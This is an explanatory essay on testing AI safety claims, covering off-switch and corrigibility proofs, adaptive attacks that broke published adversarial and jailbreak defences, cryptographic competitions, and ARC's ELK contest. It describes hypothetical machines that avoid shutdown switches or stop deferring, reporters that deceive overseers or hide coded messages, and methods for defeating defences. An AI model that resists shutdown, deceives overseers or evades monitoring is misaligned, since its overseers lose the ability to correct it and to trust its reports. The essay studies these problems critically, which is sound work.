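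An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine assigns a value of 54 to carrying on and 0 to shutting down. Carey then supposed that the programmers had hard-wired the machine to obey a shutdown command. In that case, a human who asks for the safe action, and orders a shutdown if the machine disobeys, gains 1 in 90% of games and loses nothing in the rest. But the hard-wiring fails if the machine can avoid situations in which it would receive the command. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference, which worked only if avoiding the switch left the machine worse off. The machine avoided the switch if it could gain even slightly by doing so, for example by putting the switch's parts to another use.

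The same problem arises in the worked example, because the confidence levels and error rates in the table are the machine's own estimates. A machine with a bug might be 95% sure that a harmful plan is good and estimate that people err 10% of the time. It would then value acting at 9 and waiting at 8.5, so it would bypass the switch and carry out the kind of plan the switch is meant to stop.

Carey's example shows how much the theorem depends on its assumption that the machine starts with correct beliefs about what the human might value. The example drops that assumption, so it is not strictly a counterexample. Carey wanted a shutdown mechanism that would rely on much less, ideally only on one small module whose code engineers could verify, and thought such a system was probably feasible within the same framework.

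Another objection applies even if the machine has no bugs. As it learns more about what people want, it becomes more confident, until it has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts how MIRI used this problem to argue against the research programme of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the Off-Switch Game. Soares and colleagues had already given a related example of a machine whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but which is unsure how. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

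A defender of the Off-Switch Game can reply that a machine which has correctly learned what people want is right to overrule their mistakes, as the car overrules the toddler. That is a good answer if the machine learns the right values. But developers who could be sure of that would hardly need the switch. If they can't be sure, the machine may become confident in the wrong values and stop deferring. So uncertainty may make a machine safer while it is learning, but it can't make up for a bad learning process. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also pointed out that the machine in their model can learn about the human's wishes only from the off switch. With other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

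Later papers made the limits of the result more precise. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, show that a machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains that uncertainty is not enough, because the machine might not value learning or might not be certain to learn the human's actual preferences. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a machine that knows things the human doesn't will sometimes avoid shutdown even though the human is perfectly rational, because a lack of information can make the human's decisions as unreliable as mistakes in reasoning would.

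### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposed rewarding a machine for waiting, whatever it believes about its plan. The machine adds up five utilities, each with its own weight. The weights below are one simple set that satisfies Nayebi's conditions.

| Rank | What the utility rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 7 |
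| 2 | Access to the switch: 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not | 5 |
| 3 | Truthfulness: +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| 4 | Low impact: 0 if the machine leaves other options open, −1 if it doesn't | 3 |
| 5 | The task itself: anything from −1 to +1 | 1 |

The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for disobedience. If the machine acts without approval, it scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. If it waits, it scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it also lies, has a large impact and fails at the task. Nayebi proves that under the best policy in a one-round game, the machine always waits for approval, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and, within those limits, pursues the task.

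This holds however sure the machine is and however often the human errs, so becoming certain of people's preferences doesn't give it a reason to stop deferring. The drawback is that the machine asks for approval every time, even from the toddler in the car. Carey had considered a machine that defers whenever it is indifferent, and objected that it would defer so often that there would be little point in making it autonomous.

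Deferring to a human also doesn't guarantee good results. In Nayebi's example, a careless human who approves everything lets through a plan worth −2 when shutting down is worth −1. Nayebi proves that the human won't lose on average if they are vigilant, meaning they switch the machine off whenever they expect the plan to be worse than a shutdown, given what they know. The proof also assumes that an immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

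### How far the proofs extend

Nayebi extends the guarantee to games with many rounds, in which the machine can create other agents. Utility indifference failed here because it gave the machine no reason to make its creations obey. Nayebi avoids the problem by defining agent creation so that each new agent inherits all five utilities. The rule is sensible if developers can enforce it, but the theorem assumes it, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with its own incentive to follow it. Nayebi's 2026 version partly addresses this by including changes to the machine's own utilities in the low-impact penalty.

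The theorems also allow for utilities that the machine has learned imperfectly. In one round, the chance of misbehaviour is at most C × ε, where ε combines the errors in learning and planning, and C is smaller when the safety margins between the weights are larger. For the example weights, C is about 2.3, so an ε of 0.01 limits the chance of misbehaviour to about 2.3%. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the proof requires a limit on the error in every situation, which is much harder to establish. A machine can be accurate on average and badly wrong in a rare case, and a flipped sign like the one in Carey's example would make the error so large that the bound would no longer limit the chance of misbehaviour.

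With many rounds, a further condition is hard to meet. The machine discounts the future by a factor γ, so a reward in the next round counts γ times as much as one now. The penalty for misbehaving now has to outweigh anything the machine might gain later. Nayebi bounds that gain by 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the largest score possible in one round. According to the proof's appendix in the July 2025 version, suitable weights exist for γ below one third at best, but the limit is in fact lower. For the low-impact utility, the penalty that counts is smaller than its weight, w. The three utilities above it all have larger weights, so S is more than 4w. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ must be less than one ninth. At that level, a reward three rounds away counts for less than 1/700 of one now, so the theorem covers only very short-sighted machines.

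For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. But a cap that applies equally in every round also limits the penalty for misbehaving now, so the proof would still fail once γ reached one half. The bound on misbehaviour also loosens quickly with more rounds. With γ at one ninth, it is more than 400 million times as large after ten rounds as after one. The bound gives no assurance unless the errors are almost exactly zero.

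The many-round guarantee that people benefit is weaker still. It holds only if the expected value of every safe step is at least the maximum that any step can be worth. Every safe step would therefore have to be worth exactly that maximum, and in that case the formula allows no error.

Nayebi also considers a machine that a hacker has altered. The halting-problem argument rules out any procedure that could decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi claims there is an efficient way to check that the chance of misbehaviour within a limited number of steps is exactly zero. But the inspector in the July 2025 proof simulates many runs and passes the machine if the estimated rate of misbehaviour is below a quarter, so a machine that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass.

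These gaps don't affect the one-round theorem, and Nayebi's description of the work has become more modest in some respects. In July 2025 Nayebi called it the "first implementable framework for corrigibility" and suggested how to build each utility into current language models, but acknowledged that the available measures of honesty and impact worked for short chats and not yet for agents that use tools for hours. In November 2025 Nayebi called it the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", which is a bolder claim about a narrower subject. In the paper presented at a machine ethics workshop in January 2026, Nayebi added that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs". The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund helped fund the work.

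As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an attempt to refute Nayebi's theorems. This is weak evidence that the theorems are sound, because few people may have checked them. Nayebi thanks anonymous reviewers for their comments on the workshop paper, but the published version still contains the condition that every safe step be worth the maximum. Other researchers have proposed alternatives. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the Off-Switch Game to many steps in a different way, with the original game as a special case. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that its method can make any goal of a certain basic kind corrigible.

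Even a flawless proof that a machine will obey would not settle whom it should obey. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026), a survey, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. It calls designing agents that accept correction but refuse misuse "an unsolved problem". Nayebi's highest-ranked utility rewards the machine for waiting for a human's approval, whoever that human is.

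## Published defences that failed under attack, and how cryptography tests designs

Critics have tested Nayebi's theorems far less thoroughly than a more modest safety claim, that a defence stops people from tricking a model. In three studies between 2018 and 2025, specialists attacked 34 published defences and defeated 32 of them at least in part. At least 22 of the 34 had passed peer review at leading conferences.

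### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In a typical test, a classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes, and the attacker is allowed to change the brightness of each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 256. People can't see the difference. A classifier that labels 95% of ordinary photographs correctly may mislabel all of the altered ones.

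Attackers usually find these changes using the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, and how strongly. They shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, trim any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Computing the gradient directly requires full access to the model, which researchers call the white-box setting.

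Claims about defences for image classifiers are unusually easy to test, though fooling a classifier matters far less than losing control of a superintelligence. A typical paper states what the attacker may do and what share of images the classifier will still get right, and anyone with the code can check the claim.

### Three studies of published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed without proof that they could withstand a white-box attacker. The team defeated six completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits each paper had set on the attacker. One group of defenders had measured 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues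 ran an attack of that kind and reduced accuracy to zero.

The other two defences performed as claimed. Both relied on adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to classify them correctly. The claims were modest. One model classified about 47% of images correctly under attack, and the other about 15% under a tighter limit on how much the attacker could change each image. The study covered every paper that met its criteria, so nobody could accuse it of picking out weak defences.

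Researchers responded by testing their defences harder. In 2017 almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. By 2018 a third did, and by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether the defences had improved as a result. They chose 13 recent defences accepted at three leading conferences and defeated them all. Most of the defended models were no more robust than a baseline model. The team contacted the defences' authors before publishing, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

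Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the 13 defences at random. They wanted each one to illustrate a different idea. They reported on every defence they had initially selected, so they left out none that held. If the sample had been random, 13 failures would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of such defences fail.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has ruled out, and prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against most of the defences. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For one defence, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

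The team also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set. An automated attack succeeded in 69% of those scenarios, and the old fixed attacks succeeded in none.

These percentages show whether a determined attacker can beat a defence, not how often ordinary users will. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and they accept that filters which fail against experts still help stop careless or unskilled attackers. A company could reasonably install such a filter, but it could not reasonably claim that the filter makes its model safe from attack.

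### Why the original tests misled

Many of the language-model defences were tested only against a fixed list of attack prompts that had worked on earlier models. Developers who train or tune a defence on known attacks can end up with one that blocks those attacks and little else, while a real attacker will try new ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero failure rates on public test sets were often among the easiest to break.

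The image defences failed because they hid the signal that the standard attack uses to find adversarial examples, but didn't remove the examples themselves. Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of each pixel to one of ten levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack that follows it no direction to move in. But a slightly larger change, still within the attacker's limit, can push the pixel to the next level and alter the classifier's answer.

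Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients, and seven of the nine defences they examined depended on it. Some used operations with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so the gradient changed direction each time, or passed the image through so many steps that the gradient shrank to nothing or became enormous. The designers may not have intended this, and a standard attack that gets stuck looks the same as one stopped by a good defence.

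One of the nine defences, combined with adversarial training, reportedly kept 80% accuracy against a white-box attack. But its designers had also tried adversarial examples made on a different model, and those brought accuracy down to 67%. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without it can, so the white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much. Its weaker result meant that it wasn't working properly. Athalye and colleagues' own attack brought accuracy down to 30%. Adversarial training alone achieves about 50%, so adding the defence had made the model easier to fool.

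Adaptive tests can also fail if the testers don't adapt them enough. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues found that defenders often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that succeeded used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. No single attack would have beaten all 13 defences, so the team concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated and that testers have to study each defence separately. Since then, AI models have become capable of much of this work.

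The people who build a defence are also poorly placed to notice that a test is too weak, because they have spent months on the defence and hope the attacks will fail. When an attack fails, the cause is often a correctable mistake in the attack, but the builders need some discipline to look for that mistake when they wanted the attack to fail.

### A checklist, and the case for narrower claims

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned such lessons into a checklist. Its main items are:

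- State a precise threat model, including the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- Attack the whole defence with attacks designed for it.
- Release the code and the trained model.
- Report accuracy on ordinary inputs too, since a defence that ruins the model may not be worth having.
- Check that the attacks behave sensibly. Larger changes should succeed more often, and unlimited changes should always succeed.
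- Count an input as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

Reporting only the most successful attack can greatly overstate a classifier's accuracy under attack. If two attacks each fool it on half the images, but on different halves, the reported accuracy will be 50%, even though an attacker who can use both can reduce it to zero.

The checklist also recommends trying a new attack on models known to be broken, and Kaur later asked red teams to do much the same. It recommends releasing code too, partly to save evaluators time. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as evaluating them.

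Attackers also have to stay within the threat model a defence states. If a defence claims to withstand brightness changes of up to 8 levels, fooling it with changes of 20 levels may be useful to know, but it doesn't refute the claim. Without a threat model, critics can "break" any defence with an attack it was never meant to stop.

Carlini and colleagues warn that following the list is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item. The 13 defences that failed a year later support the warning, since almost all of them had already been tested against adaptive attacks.

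A certified defence avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no permitted change to a particular input will alter the model's answer. For example, a simple classifier might multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the results and answer "cat" if the total is positive. If no pixel can change by more than ε, the total can't change by more than ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. If ε is 0.03 and that sum is 20, the total can change by at most 0.6. A photograph with a total of 0.9 is therefore safe from any attack within this limit, while one with a total of 0.4 gets no certificate. For a neural network, the proof has to bound the possible changes through many layers. The bounds usually get looser at each layer, so the certificate covers only small changes.

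If the proof is correct, no attack can succeed within its limits, so certified defences last better than others, but they also guarantee less. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that certified defences guaranteed only slight robustness on realistic photographs, while the best uncertified ones appeared to be orders of magnitude more robust. A certificate also covers only the images checked and only one kind of change, so it does not cover a new photograph, or the same photograph rotated by a few degrees. Athalye and colleagues left two ICLR 2018 defences that offered proofs out of their study, so it is not evidence that those two would have survived in practice.

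### How cryptography organises attacks before adoption

Cryptographers have had the same problem for much longer. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and a key is much quicker to replace than a design. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to AI defences, accepting a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

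The cryptographer Bruce Schneier remarked that anyone can design a cipher they cannot break themselves. A designer's failure to break their own cipher is therefore weak evidence that it is secure, and users need to know who else has tried to break it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built a selection process around this idea. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, will break much of the cryptography that lets strangers communicate securely and sign documents. In December 2016 NIST asked for replacements. Alagic, Apon and colleagues (2022), in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, describe how it narrowed the field:

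| Date | Candidates remaining |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | 82 submitted, of which NIST accepted 69 |
| January 2019 | 26 |
| July 2020 | 15 |
| July 2022 | 4 chosen as standards, 4 kept for more study |

NIST posted the candidates' specifications online, and anyone could attack the designs. Design teams could make small repairs between rounds. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024, nearly eight years after the call. A second competition, for additional signature schemes, is still running. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) encouraged members of NIST's public forum to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs.

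Designers also have to state how strong their candidate is, so even a partial attack is informative. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, where n bits means the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. If the designers claim 128 bits and somebody finds an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, nobody can carry out the attack, but the claim is false and the designers' understanding was incomplete. AI defences rarely have a comparable margin. Nasr and colleagues point out that a defence has no security in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

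### Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK

Fifteen candidates got through two public rounds, but within about a month of the end of the third, researchers had published severe attacks on three of them: GeMSS, Rainbow and SIKE. HAWK, a candidate in the second competition, was broken in 2026.

| Scheme | Scrutiny before the break | Time to recover a key |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 17 years since publication | 53 hours on a laptop, for the lowest security level |
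| SIKE | 11 years since publication of the underlying protocol | 62 minutes on one processor core, for the lowest security level |
| HAWK | 2 years of expert review in the competition | 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server, for a reduced test size only |

Rainbow, a method for signing digital documents, was one of three signature finalists in NIST's competition. It was 17 years old but had received less scrutiny than its age suggests. Beullens (2022) recounts in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* that progress on attacking it seemed to have levelled off after 2008, until its entry into the competition prompted more work. Alagic and colleagues report that an attack before the final break had cut the strength of Rainbow's various versions by 20 to 55 bits, which means that breaking them took between a million and 36 quadrillion times less work than before. Beullens then published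 an attack that recovered the secret key in a weekend, and NIST dropped the scheme.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on a shared key, was broken with less warning. Its users had to exchange some extra information in public, and researchers had used this to attack weakened variants, but none of those attacks affected SIKE itself. In a July 2022 report, NIST called SIKE promising but said it needed further study because it was relatively new. NIST advanced it to the fourth round on 5 July. By 30 July, Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, had alerted NIST's forum to a paper whose code broke SIKE's smallest standard version in about an hour.

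Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru devised the attack, and a later version of *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* puts its running time at about ten minutes. Longer keys offered little protection, as breaking the version meant for the highest security level took about 20 hours, according to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022). The code also solved, in under five minutes, a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. The underlying protocol dates from 2011 (Castryck and Decru, 2023).

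HAWK is another signature scheme, whose designers include researchers at Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI) in the Netherlands. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two CWI researchers, van Gent and Pulles (2025), proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could halve HAWK's strength in bits, but nobody knew of one that an attacker could use. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the candidates still under consideration.

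An AI model then found the symmetry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of Claude Mythos Preview read the literature, ran experiments and discussed ideas for about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. One copy rejected the crucial idea as unworkable before another made it work. The researcher in charge wasn't a specialist in lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

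The attack reduces the work of breaking HAWK's small test version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that breaking the smaller of the two versions meant for real use now takes 2¹⁰⁸ steps instead of 2¹⁵⁰, which is still far beyond any computer. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the proof. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The next day, the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK, because the straightforward repairs, such as doubling the size of its parameters, would have made it uncompetitive.

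No real system used HAWK, so the break harmed nobody, and the competition exists to find such flaws before a design is adopted. The break also suggests that surviving attack is weaker evidence of security if the attackers didn't have current AI models. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and some of the reviewers had described exactly what an attacker would need to find. Safety proposals published before 2026 have mostly faced only human critics, and usually far fewer of them than HAWK did.

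### Where the comparison breaks down

A break in a signature scheme is easy to verify. Anthropic's code takes a HAWK public key, works out an equivalent secret key and signs a message with it. NIST's own software accepts the signature, so people can confirm the break without trusting Anthropic or following the mathematics.

Confirming that an attack works is harder when nobody can run it in full. Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, in a weakened form with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Nobody can carry out the attack, because it would need the encrypted versions of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. The model took about a week to find and refine it. Two researchers who were not experts in cryptography then needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct.

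Some AI safety proposals, like HAWK, make claims that a single counterexample can refute. If a company claims that its email agent can't send customer records outside the firm, one leaked record would refute the claim. NIST's approach would suit such a claim well. The company would publish the design and state its threat model, then give outsiders time to try to break the design before anyone relies on it.

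A claim that an AI has acceptable aims, or would accept shutdown when the stakes were high, is harder to refute in this way. A misleading answer can look just like an honest one. The failure that matters might occur only when the AI has real power, which testers can't safely give it. Unlike a cipher, an AI may also behave better during a test if it can recognise one. Even for jailbreaks, Nasr and colleagues found that automated graders for harmful answers can be unreliable, so they checked every successful attack by hand.

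Cryptographers also agree on what counts as a break. NIST specified in advance what an attacker would have to do, such as forge a signature on a new message after seeing signatures on messages of the attacker's choice. People who design safe AI often have no such specification, and two experts can disagree about whether the same behaviour is a failure. Critics of these designs often can't demonstrate a break by running code, so they have to describe a situation where the design would fail and persuade others that it could happen.

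## A prize contest for making an AI report what it knows

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research group, offered cash prizes for ideas on a single problem in AI safety. It received 197 proposals. For each one, the judges tried to describe a situation in which it would fail and then asked whether that situation was possible, without building or running the proposal. The contest shows how people can review many proposed solutions at once, even if nobody can yet build the AI they are meant for.

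### The diamond in the vault

ARC calls the problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains it with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's security devices. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the cameras will show if the AI carries it out. The plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people watch the predicted video and approve a plan if the diamond is still there at the end.

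Some plans would win approval by faking what the camera shows, such as one that lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor must in some sense have computed that the picture will be there. This information is latent knowledge, which the AI uses but doesn't output. ARC wants to train an extra component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

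People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's model of events into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
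|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data cover only the top two rows, because people would label the third wrongly. Both reporters get a perfect score on these data, so the data give no reason to expect the honest one. If people mislabel even a few examples, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistakes. Asking the AI whether it is being honest doesn't help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* includes an imaginary dialogue in which a model answers "Yes" to that question because it gives whatever answer its questioner is most likely to believe.

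### Builder and breaker

ARC tests ideas with a game between a builder, who proposes solutions, and a breaker, who looks for failures. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which the training might fail, including how the predictor works inside.
3. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.
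5. The builder can reply that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that the training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder's reply succeeds, the breaker has to find another world. Otherwise the builder needs a new proposal. The breaker's world can be very unlikely, as long as it is possible, but the failure has to be clear-cut. The AI must understand the question and give a plainly wrong answer despite having the information to know it is wrong. A world in which a thief replaced the diamond's atoms one by one over many years would be too debatable.

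Christiano and colleagues play several rounds in their report. In one, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitated the watcher would get some of these cases wrong. The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a tireless watcher, who checks for every software flaw a human operator could have thought of. This reporter gets all the training cases right but would miss tampering that exploits physics no human knows.

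In another round, the builder penalises complicated reporters. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the AI's concepts and human ones, which should be simpler than the human simulator's complete model of how people think. The breaker responds by imagining a bigger predictor. The dictionary grows with the predictor, while the model of human thinking stays the same size, until the dictionary is more complicated than the model.

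ARC also wants the builder's method to take only slightly more computation than training the AI without it, so that developers have little to gain by leaving it out.

### Two prizewinning ideas

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 per proposal. To qualify, a proposal had to survive every counterexample that ARC had already published, so that anyone trying to break it would need to assume something new about the world. It didn't have to solve the problem. Holden Karnofsky, one of the entrants, described the task in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* as making a single "move and counter-move".

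One winning proposal, from Sam Marks, required the reporter's answers to change smoothly. In a hypothetical series of ten thefts, the thief puts up a screen showing a fake picture of the diamond, working twice as fast each time. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine thefts, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames, so the video looks normal. The direct translator reports the diamond gone in all ten cases. The human simulator reports it gone in the first nine but safe in the tenth, although the last two thefts are almost identical. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

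The breaker replies that a small change in the predictor's state may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change sharply too, and the penalty might favour the human simulator. The builder could try to make the predictor store its beliefs more smoothly, but ARC doubted that this was always possible. The world itself can change abruptly. For example, a slight difference in a ball's speed can decide which side of an edge it lands on.

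The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter if its answers help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. ARC credited it to 16 people or teams. True answers should help because they contain some of what the predictor has worked out, whereas the human simulator's answers contain only what a person could gather from the video.

A dishonest reporter could get around this by hiding a code in its wording. If it can phrase each answer in two ways, 20 answers can carry any of about a million messages, whatever the answers are. ARC thought a reporter could almost always do this, so a proposal that failed in this way received only an honorable mention.

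Better versions of the idea allowed only short answers and checked them for consistency. To defeat these, the breaker had to assume that the reporter could hide its coded message in its choice among the many stories that fit the video. Some details of a story can't be checked from the video, possibly including whether anyone tampered with the camera. The reporter would then use its answer about tampering to send a message to the other AI, whether or not the answer was true. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded these versions prizes even though it thought they would fail.

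### What ARC paid for

According to ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022), 32 proposals won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 more received honorable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. None solved the problem, and ARC published a counterexample to every family of winning ideas. ARC awarded no one the $50,000 prize, which it had reserved for a proposal that was new to it and either very promising or impossible to break without a new idea. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, though a few contained tricks or counterexamples that it hadn't seen.

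ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first 30 proposals earned $70,000, an average of about $2,300. The remaining 167 earned an average of about $1,200. Uneven judging may explain some of the gap, since ARC admitted that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. Later entries may also have been weaker. Winning could also become harder during the contest, because new entries had to survive any counterexample ARC had posted since it began. ARC warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

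The contest was also less independent than the public competitions that cryptographers hold. ARC set the problem, found most of the counterexamples and judged the results. It published its reasoning, so anyone could dispute a counterexample, but it let entrants decide whether to publish their proposals. The format also depended on proposals being easier to judge than to produce, which may not be true of alignment research in general.

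### The case against worst-case testing

A method that fails in one contrived world may still work well on the AI that people build. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (2021) gives an example. The builder wants an AI to design experiments that would reveal tampering. The breaker points out that the AI could instead design an experiment that does the tampering itself and produces false evidence of a problem. The builder responds by treating a vault as suspicious only if an experiment can expose a problem in very few steps, on the theory that faking one takes more steps.

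The breaker then supposes that exposing the tampering takes N steps if the AI has spent 10N + 100 steps on it. After 200 steps of tampering, exposure takes 10 steps, and the vault looks suspicious. After 2,100 steps, exposure takes 200. But tampering with an untouched vault might take little more than 100 steps, so the vault with the most thorough tampering looks safer than one with none.

ARC gave no evidence that real tampering would follow this formula, and the rules didn't require any. It accepted that the hopes behind such proposals "may hold in practice" and claimed only that they could fail. This is a weaker claim than the one in "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained", since ARC never said the problem was unsolvable. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who led the work, put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

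Christiano and colleagues defend the focus on the worst case mainly by arguing that a method that works on AI of human ability could stop working soon after AI improves further, with little warning and no time to develop another. Experiments might not reveal this in advance, because the models available in 2021 were too weak to have the problem. Researchers can also test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to program one.

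These are good reasons to look for a method that survives every counterexample, but they don't show that a method which fails one is useless. Christiano and colleagues expected that a practical attempt at ELK would use many of the ideas they had found counterexamples to. A developer choosing between such methods would need to know how likely each one is to fail, which the contest didn't measure. The breaker's stories have more force against a claimed guarantee, because a guarantee has to hold in every world that its assumptions allow. Even a method that survived every known counterexample could fail on one nobody had thought of, and ARC planned to start testing such a method in practice, not to declare the problem solved.

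### ARC's work since the contest

In November 2022 ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a different approach, in which researchers would first explain why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond in ordinary cases. The explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture looks the same but that explanation no longer applies, and a detector could raise the alarm.

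ARC suggested trying such detectors on models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers deliberately trained into them. Researchers would know which inputs contained the trigger, so they could measure how often a detector caught it. ARC also welcomed methods that worked on real neural networks even if they didn't work in the worst case. But a detector might raise a false alarm if the AI stopped a thief with a technique it never used in training, because the diamond would stay in place for a new but harmless reason. ARC also had no adequate definition of an "explanation".

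ARC has since concentrated on that more basic problem. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, a summary of the research in 2025, estimated that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people were working on it, still with the worst case in mind. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one ARC researcher's view rather than the organisation's, said that anomaly detection was "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody had managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

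ARC now tries to estimate a neural network's average behaviour by analysing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of running it on sample inputs. It hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if the model has never done so in a test. By the rule of three, showing that a failure is very rare through testing alone would take too many trials without a failure.

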